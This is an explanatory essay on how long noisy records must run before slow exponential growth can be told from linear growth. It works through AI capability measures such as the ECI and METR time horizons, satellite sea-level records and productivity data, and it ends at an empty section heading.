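# Telling slow exponential growth from linear growth early in noisy capability data

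## Linear and exponential growth, and why they start out alike

A quantity grows linearly when it gains equal amounts in equal times, and exponentially when it gains equal percentages. Savings grow linearly if someone puts 100 euros in a drawer every month. Money in an account at fixed interest grows exponentially because each year's interest earns interest in later years, which is why exponential growth is also called compounding. The two patterns look very different over a long enough run, but they start out as almost the same curve, so an observer who has only the first part of a series, with some error in every reading, often cannot tell which pattern it follows. Economists face this problem with productivity figures and epidemiologists with the first weeks of an outbreak. It has lately become pressing in artificial intelligence, where forecasts a few years out depend heavily on whether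 recent gains will compound.

A little algebra explains the resemblance. Let a quantity start at 1, let *g* be its growth rate (the fraction it gains per year at the start), and let *t* be the number of years. Linear growth gives 1 + *gt*. Exponential growth gives e^(*gt*), where e is the constant 2.718…, and this expands into a sum:

e^(*gt*) = 1 + *gt* + (*gt*)²/2 + (*gt*)³/6 + …

The sum begins with the linear formula, so the two kinds of growth differ only in the later terms. When *gt* is small, its square is much smaller. At 2% a year, the two compare as follows:

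| Years | Linear, 1 + *gt* | Exponential, e^(*gt*) | Gap as a share of the linear value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.100 | 1.105 | 0.5% |
| 10 | 1.200 | 1.221 | 1.8% |
| 20 | 1.400 | 1.492 | 6.6% |
| 40 | 1.800 | 2.226 | 23.6% |

Each time the wait doubles, the absolute gap becomes a little more than four times as large. The table makes this gap look easier to detect than it is, because it assumes that the observer knows the starting level and slope. In practice, an analyst fits the best straight line to the available data, and that line is steeper than the starting slope, which removes most of the gap. Over the first ten years at 2%, the exponential curve differs from its best straight line by at most about 0.4% of the starting value. How long the analyst must wait depends on the size of this remaining bend, the curvature of the series, relative to the scatter in the data.

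Exponential growth has a fixed doubling time, equal to 0.693 divided by the growth rate *g*, or about 35 years at 2%. With linear growth, each doubling takes longer than the last. A quantity that adds 2% of its starting value every year takes 50 years to double and another 100 to double again. Its percentage growth rate falls steadily, reaching about 1.1% a year by year 40.

### Ordinary and logarithmic axes

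On an ordinary axis, equal distances represent equal amounts, so linear growth makes a straight line and exponential growth curves upward. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100. Exponential growth then makes a straight line whose slope gives the growth rate, and linear growth makes a curve that flattens as it rises. With ten years of data at 2% annual growth, a reader would struggle to see either curve bend.

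A logarithmic axis also makes large changes in the growth rate easy to miss. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd plots the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, on such an axis, and the line looks nearly straight. Yet revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised 8-fold in the part of 2026 that Todd had data for. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total may have sped up only because Anthropic made up a growing share of it. The sum of two exponentials with different constant growth rates bends upward on a logarithmic axis, and the bend fades once the faster one makes up most of the total.

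### The AI measurements

Most measurements of AI progress start from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a score, usually a percentage. A single benchmark is a poor measure of long-run progress. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* that a benchmark can't distinguish between models that all score 0% or all score 100%, and that models now pass through the informative middle very quickly. The research group Epoch AI therefore maintains the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines 41 benchmarks to give each model one score on a common scale. GPT-4, from March 2023, scores 126. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

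METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, uses a different measure called the time horizon, which is the task length, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. A model attempts over a hundred software tasks, most of which human experts have also completed while being timed. METR then fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time, and the time horizon is the point where the curve crosses 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes and found that the frontier horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

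The ECI has risen roughly linearly, while the time horizon has risen exponentially. If each extra index point goes with a fixed percentage increase in hours, these are the same progress on two scales, since an index point has no natural size. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) accordingly takes the logarithm of the time horizon before fitting any trend. On that scale, a straight line means exponential growth in hours, and an exponential curve means growth whose percentage rate keeps rising. The natural measure of pace is thus index points per year for the ECI and doublings per year for the time horizon.

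### A jump, a faster pace and a compounding pace

Suppose an index has been gaining 10 points a year and then gains 20. Three different changes could explain this. A jump raises the level once and leaves the later pace unchanged. A faster pace multiplies the rate of progress once, and the index continues on a steeper straight line. With a compounding pace, the rate keeps rising and the line bends upward. The table below assumes a jump of 10 points, a faster pace of 20 points a year, and a compounding pace whose yearly gain starts at 20 points and rises by a quarter each year.

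| Points gained after | No change | Jump | Faster pace | Compounding pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 years | 20 | 30 | 40 | 45 |
| 3 years | 30 | 40 | 60 | 76 |
| 5 years | 50 | 60 | 100 | 164 |

After one year, the three gains are identical. After two years, the jump might be visible in a noisy index, but a faster pace and a compounding one differ by only 5 points.

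People often describe an improvement as a "constant-factor gain", which can mean either a one-time jump or a faster pace of growth. If a model series has a time horizon of one hour that doubles every seven months, a twofold jump raises the horizon to 2 hours immediately and 4 hours seven months later. A twofold faster pace cuts the doubling time to three and a half months, so the horizon also reaches 4 hours after seven months. Three and a half years after the gain, the horizon is 128 hours with the jump and 4,096 hours with the faster pace, compared with 64 hours with no gain. The jump keeps the series seven months ahead of its old schedule, while the lead from a faster pace grows every month.

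On a logarithmic axis, the jump in this example appears as a step between two parallel lines. On an ordinary axis marked in hours, the same jump adds 1 hour at first and 64 hours by the end, so a careless reader could mistake it for a faster pace. On whichever scale the earlier record was straight, a faster pace appears as a kink and a compounding pace as a smooth bend.

A faster pace may also be temporary. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, estimates that the time horizon is growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, which means the doubling time has fallen from roughly seven months to three and a half. The post forecasts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizable share of spending on compute. If that happens, the record will look like a jump spread over two or three years.

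Real gains can also combine a jump with a steeper slope. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, first appeared in September 2024. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI scores have since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. The two fitted lines are also nearly 5 points apart at the changeover, so there was a jump as well. At those rates, the steeper slope had added as much as the jump within about seven months, and the gap has kept widening since.

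An earlier Epoch AI analysis of the same index, with data to December 2025, found that growth rose from about 8 to 15 points a year in April 2024. It found no jump in scores, but it could not have found one because its method required the lines before and after the break to meet. It also did not test a smooth exponential curve against the broken line, so the kind of gain it found depends partly on the kinds it allowed for.

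The dispute over Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, shows most clearly why the difference matters. Ajeya Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) reports that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found capabilities at the company had improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as before. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. If the pace changed only once, Anthropic makes two years' worth of progress at the old rate in each calendar year. If the acceleration compounds, Cotra writes, naive extrapolation gives superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, within a year.

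### Noise, false alarms and power

Noise is scatter in the data that does not come from the trend. In AI measurements, its many sources include the small number of very long tasks and luck in a model's attempts. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, but Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. That range spans more than three and a half doublings, which would take about two years at the old rate of one doubling every seven months. A single measurement could therefore fit anywhere along about two years of the trend.

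Estimates of a trend's slope can be more robust than estimates of its level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's figures to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. A systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. An error shared by all models shifts the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length would change the slope, and ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR had introduced one by having stronger people attempt the harder tasks.

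An analyst working with noisy data needs a rule for when to announce a change. Any such rule can produce a false alarm, announcing a change that did not happen, or a miss, failing to announce one that did. The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real change.

In the 2% example, suppose the series starts at 100 and an observer who knows the starting level and slope exactly takes one reading after ten years. Linear growth predicts 120.0 and exponential growth 122.1. Suppose also that the noise in the reading is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2. If the observer declares the growth exponential whenever the reading exceeds 123.3, the false-alarm rate for a truly linear series is the customary 5%. The test's power, its chance of detecting real exponential growth, is then only 28%. Lowering the threshold to 121 raises the power to about 72% but also raises the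 false-alarm rate to 31%. Waiting helps far more than changing the threshold. After twenty years the two predictions are 140.0 and 149.2, and a test with a 5% false-alarm rate has a power above 99%. An observer who must also estimate the slope from the data has to wait longer.

Testing more series makes a false alarm more likely. Twenty independent tests at the 5% level, on twenty series in which nothing has changed, will produce at least one false alarm 64% of the time. When a test has low power, it is easy to mistake a null result for evidence that nothing changed. Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures of AI capability, and three showed it strongly. The fourth, an index built from a coding benchmark called WeirdML V2, showed no sign of it. Progress on that benchmark may have kept its old pace, since models get only five attempts at each task and no outside tools, and developers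 have not concentrated on that kind of work. But the WeirdML record also includes only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which leaves little power to detect a break.

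## How long the data must run: the arithmetic

A rough estimate of the wait needs only the growth rate and the size of the noise. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, imagine an observer who knows a quantity's starting level, 1, and its starting growth rate *g*, but not whether the growth is linear or exponential. After *t* years the two forecasts are 1 + *gt* and e^(*gt*). If the noise in a reading has standard deviation σ, the forecasts are *n* standard deviations apart once

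e^*x* − 1 − *x* = *n*σ, where *x* = *gt*.

For small *x* the left side is close to *x*²/2, so

*t* ≈ √(2*n*σ)/*g*.

With growth of 2% a year, noise of 1% and a separation of two standard deviations, this comes to √0.04/0.02, or 10 years (9.7 using the exact equation). The wait is longer if the noise grows in proportion to the level. Jones and colleagues estimate about 12 years in that case, although solving their condition with noise at 1% of the current level gives a little under 11. The wait falls by half if the growth rate doubles, but by only 29% if the noise is halved.

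With a separation of two standard deviations, one reading and a two-sided test at the 5% level, the observer would recognise exponential growth only about half the time. Researchers usually aim for a power of 80%, which takes a separation of 2.8 standard deviations. Of this, 1.96 reaches the test's threshold and another 0.84 puts four readings in five beyond it. This lengthens the wait in the example from about 10 years to about 11 and a half. All the waits calculated below use this standard, and the square of the separation, about 7.85, appears in every formula.

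### When the observer has to fit the line

That estimate takes the starting level and slope as known. Usually both have to be estimated from the same noisy data, which makes the wait much longer.

Write the series as *a* + *bt* + *ct*²/2 plus noise. The curvature *c* is the amount by which the slope increases each year. An exponential that starts at 1 has *c* = *g*², because the squared term in its expansion is (*gt*)²/2. An observer who knew *a* and *b* could subtract them and would see the whole of *ct*²/2, which reaches *cT*²/2 at the end of a record of *T* years. An observer who fits a straight line sees only what the line leaves over. With *u* for time measured from the middle of the record, the leftover is

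*c*(*u*² − *T*²/12)/2.

The remaining gap is *cT*²/12 at each end of the record, which is a sixth of the original gap. In the middle, it is half as large and has the opposite sign.

The power of the test depends on the sum of the squared departures over all readings. With *m* readings a year, evenly spread, the sum is *mc*²*T*⁵/20 for the observer who knows the start and *mc*²*T*⁵/720 for the one who fits the line. Power reaches 80% when the sum equals 7.85σ². For the fitted line this gives

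*T*⁵ ≈ 5652σ²/(*mc*²),

since 7.85 × 720 = 5652. For the observer who knows the start, the constant is 157. The ratio of the two constants is 36, and the fifth root of 36 is just over 2. Having to estimate the level and slope therefore doubles the wait, whatever the growth rate, the noise or the number of readings.

In the 2% example with one reading a year, *c* is 0.0004 and *T*⁵ is about 3.5 million, so *T* is about 20 years. An observer who knew the start and used every annual reading would need 10 years. The later terms of the exponential add a little bend, which reduces the 20 years to about 19. Even then the bend is hard to see by eye, because the curve rises above the fitted line by only about 1.4 standard deviations at the two ends.

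These figures assume that the noise is normally distributed with constant size and that errors are independent from one reading to the next. But errors often carry over from year to year, which statisticians call autocorrelation. The record then contains fewer independent readings than it appears to, so the data must cover a longer period.

### Jumps and changes of pace

A one-off gain is easier to detect than curvature, provided that the analyst knows the earlier trend and the date of the change. After a jump of size *J*, every later reading lies *J* above the old trend. The squared departures add up to *mJ*²*T*, where *T* now counts the years since the change, and the wait is

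*T* ≈ 7.85σ²/(*mJ*²).

If the pace rises by δ instead, the gap starts at zero and reaches δ*T*. The early readings then say little, the sum is *m*δ²*T*³/3, and

*T*³ ≈ 23.6σ²/(*m*δ²).

This is the wait for seeing that the series has left its old trend, which a jump could also explain. To tell a faster pace from a jump, the analyst has to fit a new line to the later readings, with its own level, and check whether it is steeper than the old one. Fitting the level uses up three quarters of the evidence. The sum falls to *m*δ²*T*³/12, and

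*T*³ ≈ 94.2σ²/(*m*δ²).

The constant is four times as large, which multiplies the wait by the cube root of four, making it about 59% longer. An analyst who needs a year to see that something has changed needs about seven more months to show that the change was more than a jump.

### A worked example for a capability index

Suppose an index has been gaining 15 points a year, close to the pace Epoch AI found for its own index after April 2024. Suppose also that six new models a year enter the record and that their scores scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of 2 points. The last two numbers are assumptions. The table's third column gives the time needed to tell a faster pace from a jump, or a compounding pace from any straight line.

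| Change in the index | Time until it has visibly left the old trend | Time until the kind of change is clear | Releases by each date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump of 3 points | 7 months | – | 3 or 4 |
| Pace doubles, to 30 points a year | 5 months | 8 months | 2 or 3; 4 |
| Pace rises by half, to 22.5 | 8 months | 1 year | 4; 6 |
| Pace rises by a fifth, to 18 | 1.2 years | 1.9 years | 7; 11 |
| Pace keeps rising, by 7.5 points a year each year | 1.1 years | 2.3 years | 7; 14 |
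| Pace keeps rising, by 1.5 points a year each year | 2.2 years | 4.4 years | 13; 26 |

In the last row, the pace rises each year by 10% of its starting value. An analyst can be reasonably sure that the line bends after 4.4 years, when the pace is already 44% above its starting value. The wait depends on which other explanations the analyst has to rule out. If the only alternative is that the old trend continued, 2.2 years are enough. If the pace may also have risen once, but without a jump, the constant in the curvature formula is 2512 and the wait is 3.8 years. If a jump is also possible, the wait is 4.4 years.

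The shortest waits in the table are the least reliable. A doubled pace is detectable after five months, but only two or three models have come out by then. If releases come two and four months after the change, the later one carries 80% of the weight in the test. If the first is exactly on the old trend, a score 4.4 points above that trend on the second is enough to indicate a change. A model that happens to suit the index's benchmarks could score that high without any change of pace. The calculation also takes the size of the noise from the earlier record. An analyst who instead had to estimate the noise by fitting a line to the four releases of the first eight months would need an effect of 4.3 standard errors, rather than 1.96, to reach the 5% level.

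The old trend is also uncertain. If the earlier record covers only two years, at the same six releases a year, its slope is uncertain by about 1 point a year. This hardly matters for detecting a doubled pace, but for a pace that rises by a fifth, it lengthens the wait from 1.9 years to about 3.8. With four years of earlier data, the wait is 2.0 years.

It is much harder to tell a kink from a smooth bend. Suppose the pace changes once, exactly halfway through the record, on a date the analyst knows. A single straight line fits such a series badly, but a parabola fits it well: it accounts for fifteen sixteenths of the squared departures from the line. The small remainder gives

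*T*³ ≈ 24,115σ²/(*m*δ²),

where *T* is the length of the whole record, before and after the change. For the index in the example, a doubling of the pace takes about 4.1 years of data in total, two on each side of the break. A rise of a fifth takes about 12. So an analyst may be sure within a year that progress is faster, and that the change was more than a jump, and still have no good evidence on whether the pace will go on rising.

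### What shortens the wait

Better data shorten the wait only modestly because the curvature formula contains the fifth power of *T*. Taking twelve times as many readings, for example monthly instead of yearly, cuts the wait by about 39%, and halving the noise cuts it by about 24%. In the 2% example, the 20 years become 12 and 15 respectively. Extending the record by 15% helps as much as doubling the number of readings. The gains are larger for detecting a change of pace, 56% and 37%, because that formula has a cube.

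All this holds only if the extra readings have independent errors. Twelve monthly readings that share the same error give little more information than a single annual reading. Similarly, several models built on one base and released together probably provide fewer independent readings than there are models.

A higher growth rate shortens the wait more than anything else. Growth at 4% a year has four times the curvature of growth at 2%, which cuts the wait from 20 years to about 12. Slow exponential growth is hard to tell from linear growth because its curvature is the square of the growth rate, which is already small.

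### The test case of sea level

Climate scientists have faced the same problem with sea level. Global mean sea level is rising, and climate models project that it will rise faster as the oceans warm and the ice sheets melt. Several groups calculated how long the records would have to be to show this acceleration, and there are now enough data to check their calculations. Acceleration here means the yearly increase in the rate of rise, in millimetres per year per year (mm/yr²), which is the curvature *c* in the formulas above.

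*Timescales for detecting a significant acceleration in sea level rise* (Haigh, Wahl and colleagues, 2014) estimated when standard tests would detect an acceleration in ten tide-gauge records, their average, and a reconstruction of the global mean since 1880. The study extended each record to 2100 along four projected paths, with a rise of 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2 metres by the end of the century, and added 10,000 versions of random noise modelled on the historical record to each path. At individual tide gauges, the curvature test would give a consistently significant result only in the 2020s on the two higher paths and as late as the 2030s on the two lower ones. In the historical data, gauge records shorter than about 130 years rarely had a significant acceleration. New York had one over its full record from 1856 to 2009, but not over 1880–2009.

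The second test compared the slope over the latest stretch of years with the slopes over all earlier stretches of the same length. In the global reconstruction, 40-year stretches would show an unprecedented rate by the mid to late 2010s on the higher paths and by the late 2010s or early 2020s on the lower ones. With ten-year stretches, which many earlier studies had used, a rise of half a metre would produce no clear result in any of the twelve records until after 2100. Most of the difference arises because the standard error of a fitted slope shrinks with the length of the stretch to the power 1.5, which makes a slope over 40 years about eight times as precise as one over ten.

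Haigh and colleagues showed that on the paths to 0.5 and 1 metre of sea-level rise, the acceleration would not pass 0.1 mm/yr² until the second half of the century. This answered Houston and Dean, who had argued that if the high projections were right, a marked acceleration should already have been visible. Both sides should have expected to find no significant acceleration yet, so its absence was not evidence for either.

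Jordà (2014), in *Detection time for global and regional sea level trends and accelerations*, required estimates to be within 20% of the true value, a stricter test than statistical significance. A global rise of 50 centimetres in a century takes 5 to 15 years of data to measure if it is linear, at 5 mm a year, but 45 to 85 years if it comes entirely from acceleration. (Jordà writes this acceleration as 0.05 mm/yr², the coefficient of *t*². In the convention used here it is 0.1 mm/yr².) The accelerating rise takes longer to measure because it changes the level very little in the first decades, when natural swings easily hide it.

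Jordà also found that a short record makes the noise look smaller than it is. Using 20 years of satellite data to describe natural variability, he got an average wait of 18 years to detect a local trend of 2 mm a year. With 55 years of output from an ocean model, which included swings lasting decades, the average was 59 years. He similarly suspected that the dates in Haigh and colleagues were too early, because their noise model carried errors over only from one year to the next. Anyone who estimates σ for the formulas above from a few years of data also risks underestimating the noise.

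### What the satellites found

Satellites have measured global sea level continuously since 1993, with much less scatter than any single tide gauge. Their record is a fair test of the curvature formula. The acceleration now appears to be about 0.08 mm/yr², and monthly values scatter around a smooth curve by about 2.6 mm. If monthly errors were independent, the formula would give a wait of 14 years. If errors persist so long that a whole year counts as one reading, the wait is about 23 years.

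After 23 years, the sea level record showed no sign of acceleration. Fasullo, Nerem and Hamlington (2016), in *Is the detection of accelerated sea level rise imminent?*, reported that the rate of rise had fallen from 3.5 mm a year in the first decade to 2.7 in the second. They attributed this to the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo, which cooled the oceans and lowered sea level by 5 to 7 mm just before the record began. As sea level recovered, the rise in the early years looked unusually fast. An acceleration of 0.08 mm/yr² makes a 23-year record differ from its best straight line by only about 3.5 mm at each end, so a disturbance of this size in the first few years could hide it completely. Fasullo and colleagues predicted that the acceleration would emerge within a decade if no other large volcano erupted.

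Two years later, with 25 years of data, Nerem and colleagues (2018), in *Climate-change–driven accelerated sea-level rise detected in the altimeter era*, estimated an acceleration of 0.084 ± 0.025 mm/yr². They could detect it this early because they first removed the effects of the eruption and of El Niño, the warming of the tropical Pacific that recurs every few years. Haigh and colleagues had recommended this after finding that removing known sources of variability would allow detection at tide gauges up to two decades earlier. The detection date also fell within the period Haigh and colleagues had given for the global record, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems because they had used a longer, noisier series and a different test.

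The first detection was uncertain. *A revised acceleration rate from the altimetry-derived global mean sea level record* (2019) covered the data from 1993 to mid-2016 and found that the result depended on the calibration of the first satellite. Dropping one correction made the acceleration significant, and recalibrating against another satellite made it insignificant again. According to *Contemporary sea-level changes from global to local scales* (2022), the measurement uncertainty for 1993–2017 may be no better than 0.07 mm/yr² at the 90% level, nearly as large as the acceleration itself. Taking more readings does not average away the error from a slowly drifting instrument.

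More years did help. Hamlington, Bellas-Manley and colleagues (2024), in *The rate of global sea level rise doubled*, left the natural swings in the data and recalculated the acceleration with successively longer records:

| Length of record | Acceleration, mm/yr², with 90% interval |
|---|---|
| 25 years | 0.09 ± 0.09 |
| 28 years | 0.09 ± 0.07 |
| 31 years | 0.08 ± 0.06 |

The estimate barely moved while its interval narrowed by a third. The formula predicts a slightly faster narrowing, to about ±0.05, but it underestimates the width itself. For 31 years of data with one independent reading a year, it gives about ±0.02, a third of the published figure, because it leaves out instrument errors and swings that last several years. If we scale from the published interval instead, a record would need to run for about 34 years to have an 80% chance of revealing an acceleration of this size. By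 then the rate of rise will have more than doubled, since Hamlington and colleagues put it at 2.1 mm a year at the start of 1993 and 4.5 mm a year at the end of 2023.

The newest estimates are similar. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improved closure of the global mean sea level budget from observational advances*, give 0.083 ± 0.049 mm/yr² for 1993–2023, after correcting a drift in one satellite's instrument that had added 0.015 mm/yr². For the longer period from 1960, which relies on tide gauges for the early decades, they find 0.072 ± 0.018 mm/yr². This interval is less than half as wide as the one for 1993–2023, but independent errors of constant size would have made it about six times narrower. They warn that the satellite-era result is sensitive to the choice of start and end dates.

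Local records have taken longer to show acceleration, as Haigh and colleagues expected. Iz and Shum (2022), in *Minimum record length for detecting a prospective uniform sea level acceleration*, calculated the required length separately for 19 tide gauges, because the size and autocorrelation of the swings vary by location. Pooling neighbouring gauges can help. Riva, Timmermans and colleagues (2022), in *Evidence of regional sea-level rise acceleration for the North Sea*, combined eight 100-year records from the southern North Sea and were the first to detect a common break in them, in the early 1990s. They were looking for a sudden change of slope, which, if large, takes less data to detect than a gradual bend.

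Researchers now disagree about whether global sea level rise has accelerated steadily or changed pace abruptly. Leclercq, Oelsmann and colleagues (2026), in *Abrupt trend change in global mean sea level and its components*, fitted the satellite data from 1993 to 2024 with a single straight line, a steadily accelerating curve, and two straight lines that meet at the end of 2011. The two lines fit best, with sea level rising 2.9 mm a year before the break and 4.1 mm a year after it. In the terms used for AI, they found a switch to a faster linear pace where earlier studies had seen compounding growth.

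The strength of that finding depends on how the noise is modelled. Leclercq and colleagues compared the models with the Akaike information criterion, a score that improves with a closer fit and adds a penalty of 2 for each fitted number; lower is better. The two lines lead by 72 points, which is overwhelming, if every month's error is independent, but by only 1.3 if errors carry over from one month to the next. Two other treatments of the noise give leads of 4.5 and 7.8. These scores also leave out a penalty for choosing the break date, and adding 2 for it would turn the lead of 1.3 into a deficit of 0.7. The kink formula also suggests that the satellite record, at 32 years, is too short. For a change of 1.2 mm a year and one independent reading a year, telling a break from a bend takes more than 40 years of data.

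The two descriptions give different forecasts. Hamlington and colleagues extrapolate a steady acceleration to a rate of about 6.5 mm a year by 2050, whereas the second of the two straight lines would keep the rate at 4.1 mm a year. Leclercq and colleagues think natural climate cycles were probably the main cause of the change, in which case even the 4.1 mm rate might not last. In ESA's *Global sea level rise is not steady*, Sarah Connors, one of Leclercq's colleagues, calls this the key question for research.

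## Noise that carries over from year to year: the dispute over productivity growth

The evidence for a break in sea-level rise is overwhelming if each month's error is independent, but weak if errors carry over from one month to the next. Economists who study productivity face a more severe version of this problem, because one good or bad year can permanently shift the level of productivity.

### Scatter and shocks that stay

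A misread thermometer spoils one reading and leaves the next unaffected. An invention raises output in the year it comes into use and in every year after that. Errors of the first kind scatter around a fixed trend:

*y*ₜ = *a* + *bt* + *e*ₜ

Shocks of the second kind stay in the level. Each reading starts from the previous one, adds the usual gain *b*, and adds a new shock:

*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + *b* + *n*ₜ

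Statisticians call this a random walk with drift. The level has no tendency to return to its original trend line. After *t* years it contains the sum of *t* shocks, so its typical distance from that line grows with the square root of *t*.

The slope of a random walk is much harder to estimate than the slope of a trend with scatter around it. The best estimate is the last reading minus the first, divided by the number of years between them, and the other readings add nothing. With 40 annual readings and noise of 1%, the standard error of the slope is about 0.014 percentage points a year if the noise is scatter, and 0.16 if it consists of shocks that carry over from year to year.

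One-off gains are also harder to detect in a random walk, because every year's shock is itself a small jump. Only the change in the year of the gain can help distinguish it from a shock, so later readings add nothing. With yearly shocks of 1%, a gain must be about 2.8% to have an 80% chance of being detected. A faster pace does become detectable with time. If the analyst knows the old pace exactly and the pace rises by δ, detecting the rise takes about 7.85σ²/δ² years of annual readings, where σ is the size of the yearly shocks. For a rise from 2% to 3% a year with the same 1% shocks, this is 8 years, compared with 3 if the noise is scatter.

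The noise can also grow with the level. A constant shock might be 0.01 at every level, while a proportional shock of 1% is 0.01 when the level is 1 and 0.03 when the level is 3. Proportional noise has a constant size on a logarithmic axis. Economists usually pair exponential growth with proportional noise, and linear growth with noise of constant size. Comparing the two models then tests the assumptions about trend and noise together.

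### What autocorrelation does to the wait

Between independent scatter and a random walk lie errors that fade gradually. In the simplest version, each error equals a fraction φ of the previous one plus something new, so φ is the correlation between neighbouring readings. In a long record, *n* such readings say about as much about the trend as

*n*(1 − φ)/(1 + φ)

independent ones. With φ = 0.5 a third of the readings count, and with φ = 0.8 a ninth.

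Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues (1998), in *Factors affecting the detection of trends*, turned this into a planning rule for environmental monitoring. Let ω be the yearly trend, σ the standard deviation of the noise in monthly readings, and φ the correlation from one month to the next. The number of years needed to detect the trend is about

*n*\* ≈ [(3.3σ/|ω|) × √((1 + φ)/(1 − φ))]^(2/3)

This formula is for a 5% test with 90% power. It is the cube formula given earlier for a change of slope, applied to twelve readings a year, with higher test power and an allowance for autocorrelation. With one reading a year and the same σ and φ, the wait is 2.3 times as long.

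With monthly noise of 10%, a trend of 5% a decade takes 16.3 years to detect if the errors are independent, 23.4 years if φ is 0.5 and 33.3 years if φ is 0.8. An analyst who overlooks a φ of 0.5 will therefore expect to detect the trend about seven years too early.

The analyst also has to estimate φ, usually from a short record. Weatherhead and colleagues give the example of ozone measurements at Tateno in Japan, where the formula gives a wait of about 14 years. If φ were estimated from two years of data, the 95% interval for the wait would run from 9 to 20 years; with five years of data, it would run from 11 to 17. A change of instrument that shifts the level by an unknown amount halfway through the record lengthens the wait by up to 59%, the same increase as for telling a faster pace from a jump.

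In the running example of 2% growth and 1% noise, the kind of noise makes a large difference. The table assumes that growth is truly exponential, that the analyst takes one reading a year and has to fit the line, and that the test has a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power.

| Kind of noise | What the 1% measures | Years needed to reject linear growth |
|---|---|---|
| Independent scatter | Spread around the trend | 19 |
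| Scatter with φ = 0.5 | Spread around the trend | 23 |
| Scatter with φ = 0.8 | Spread around the trend | 28 |
| Random walk, shocks of constant size | Each year's shock, relative to the starting level | 31 |
| Random walk, proportional shocks | Each year's shock, relative to the current level | 40 |

Showing that growth is linear takes longer than showing that it is exponential. If growth is truly linear and the yearly shocks of 1% are permanent and proportional, an analyst needs about 74 years to reject exponential growth at a steady rate. The evidence is a slow fall in the growth rate, from 2% to 0.8% over that time.

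Analysts often can't tell which row of the table applies. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) collected cost records for dozens of technologies. Many of the records covered only 15 or 20 years, and most were much too short for the standard tests of whether shocks persist.

### The case for linear productivity growth

Total factor productivity, or TFP, is output per unit of combined inputs. Economists usually assume that output equals *A* × *K*^α × *L*^(1−α), where *K* is capital, *L* is hours worked and α is about 0.3. They measure output, capital and hours, and TFP is the *A* that makes the equation hold. It therefore reflects technology, better organisation, and any errors in the other measurements.

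Growth theory has treated TFP as exponential since the 1950s. Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, argued that it is linear. His two models give these forecasts for τ years ahead:

- exponential: *A*ₜ × (1 + *g*)^τ
- linear: *A*ₜ + *b*τ

He fitted both models to US data for 1947–1983 and used them to predict 1984–2019. They fit the first period about equally well, but the linear forecast stayed close to actual TFP while the exponential one ended far above it. With TFP set to 1 in 1947, the linear trend adds 0.0245 a year and reaches about 2.8 in 2019. An exponential curve that matches this line in 1947 and 1983 would reach 3.5 in 2019.

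Measured against an exponential trend, US productivity growth has slowed, and economists have spent decades trying to explain why. If the trend is linear, the falling growth rate needs no special explanation, because a constant gain is a shrinking percentage of a rising level. With 1947 productivity set to 1, a gain of 0.0245 a year is 2.45% of the 1947 level but only 0.9% of the 2019 level.

A single split of the data might favour one model by luck, so Philippon also made forecasts from every year after 1900, each using only the data up to that point. He updated the estimates of *b* and *g* with a weighted average that reacts to new data about as quickly as a 20-year moving average. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) as a share of average TFP.

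| Data | Forecast horizon | Linear | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, 1890–2019 | 10 years | 0.086 | 0.107 |
| US, 1890–2019 | 20 years | 0.145 | 0.209 |
| 23 countries, 1890–2019 | 10 years | 0.130 | 0.171 |
| 23 countries, 1950–2019 | 10 years | 0.102 | 0.162 |

The linear model did better in all 23 countries, but this is weaker evidence than 23 independent results would be, because rich countries share technologies and recessions. Philippon himself notes that the exponential model finds a slowdown almost everywhere. A common slowdown, whatever its cause, would count against that model in all the countries at once.

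Linearity also depends on how economists define productivity. Some models treat technology as a multiplier on labour, and the corresponding productivity measure is *A* raised to the power 1/(1 − α), an exponent of about 1.4. If *A* grows linearly, this measure curves upward. Philippon found that two measures of post-war US productivity grow almost linearly. One is ordinary TFP including the gains from better education, and the other is the labour-based measure excluding them. He sees no clear statistical reason to prefer either.

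The choice of model makes a large difference because in the exponential model every gain multiplies all later gains. Philippon calculates that if the productivity boom of the 1930s had come two decades earlier, TFP today would be 58% higher under the exponential model and 10% higher under the linear one. Assuming a constant population, he forecasts that US output in 2060 will be 2.0 times its 2020 level with exponential TFP and 1.6 times with linear TFP. Even in the linear case, output per worker rises by larger amounts each year because capital accumulates alongside TFP, but its percentage growth rate falls towards zero.

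### The objection from likelihoods

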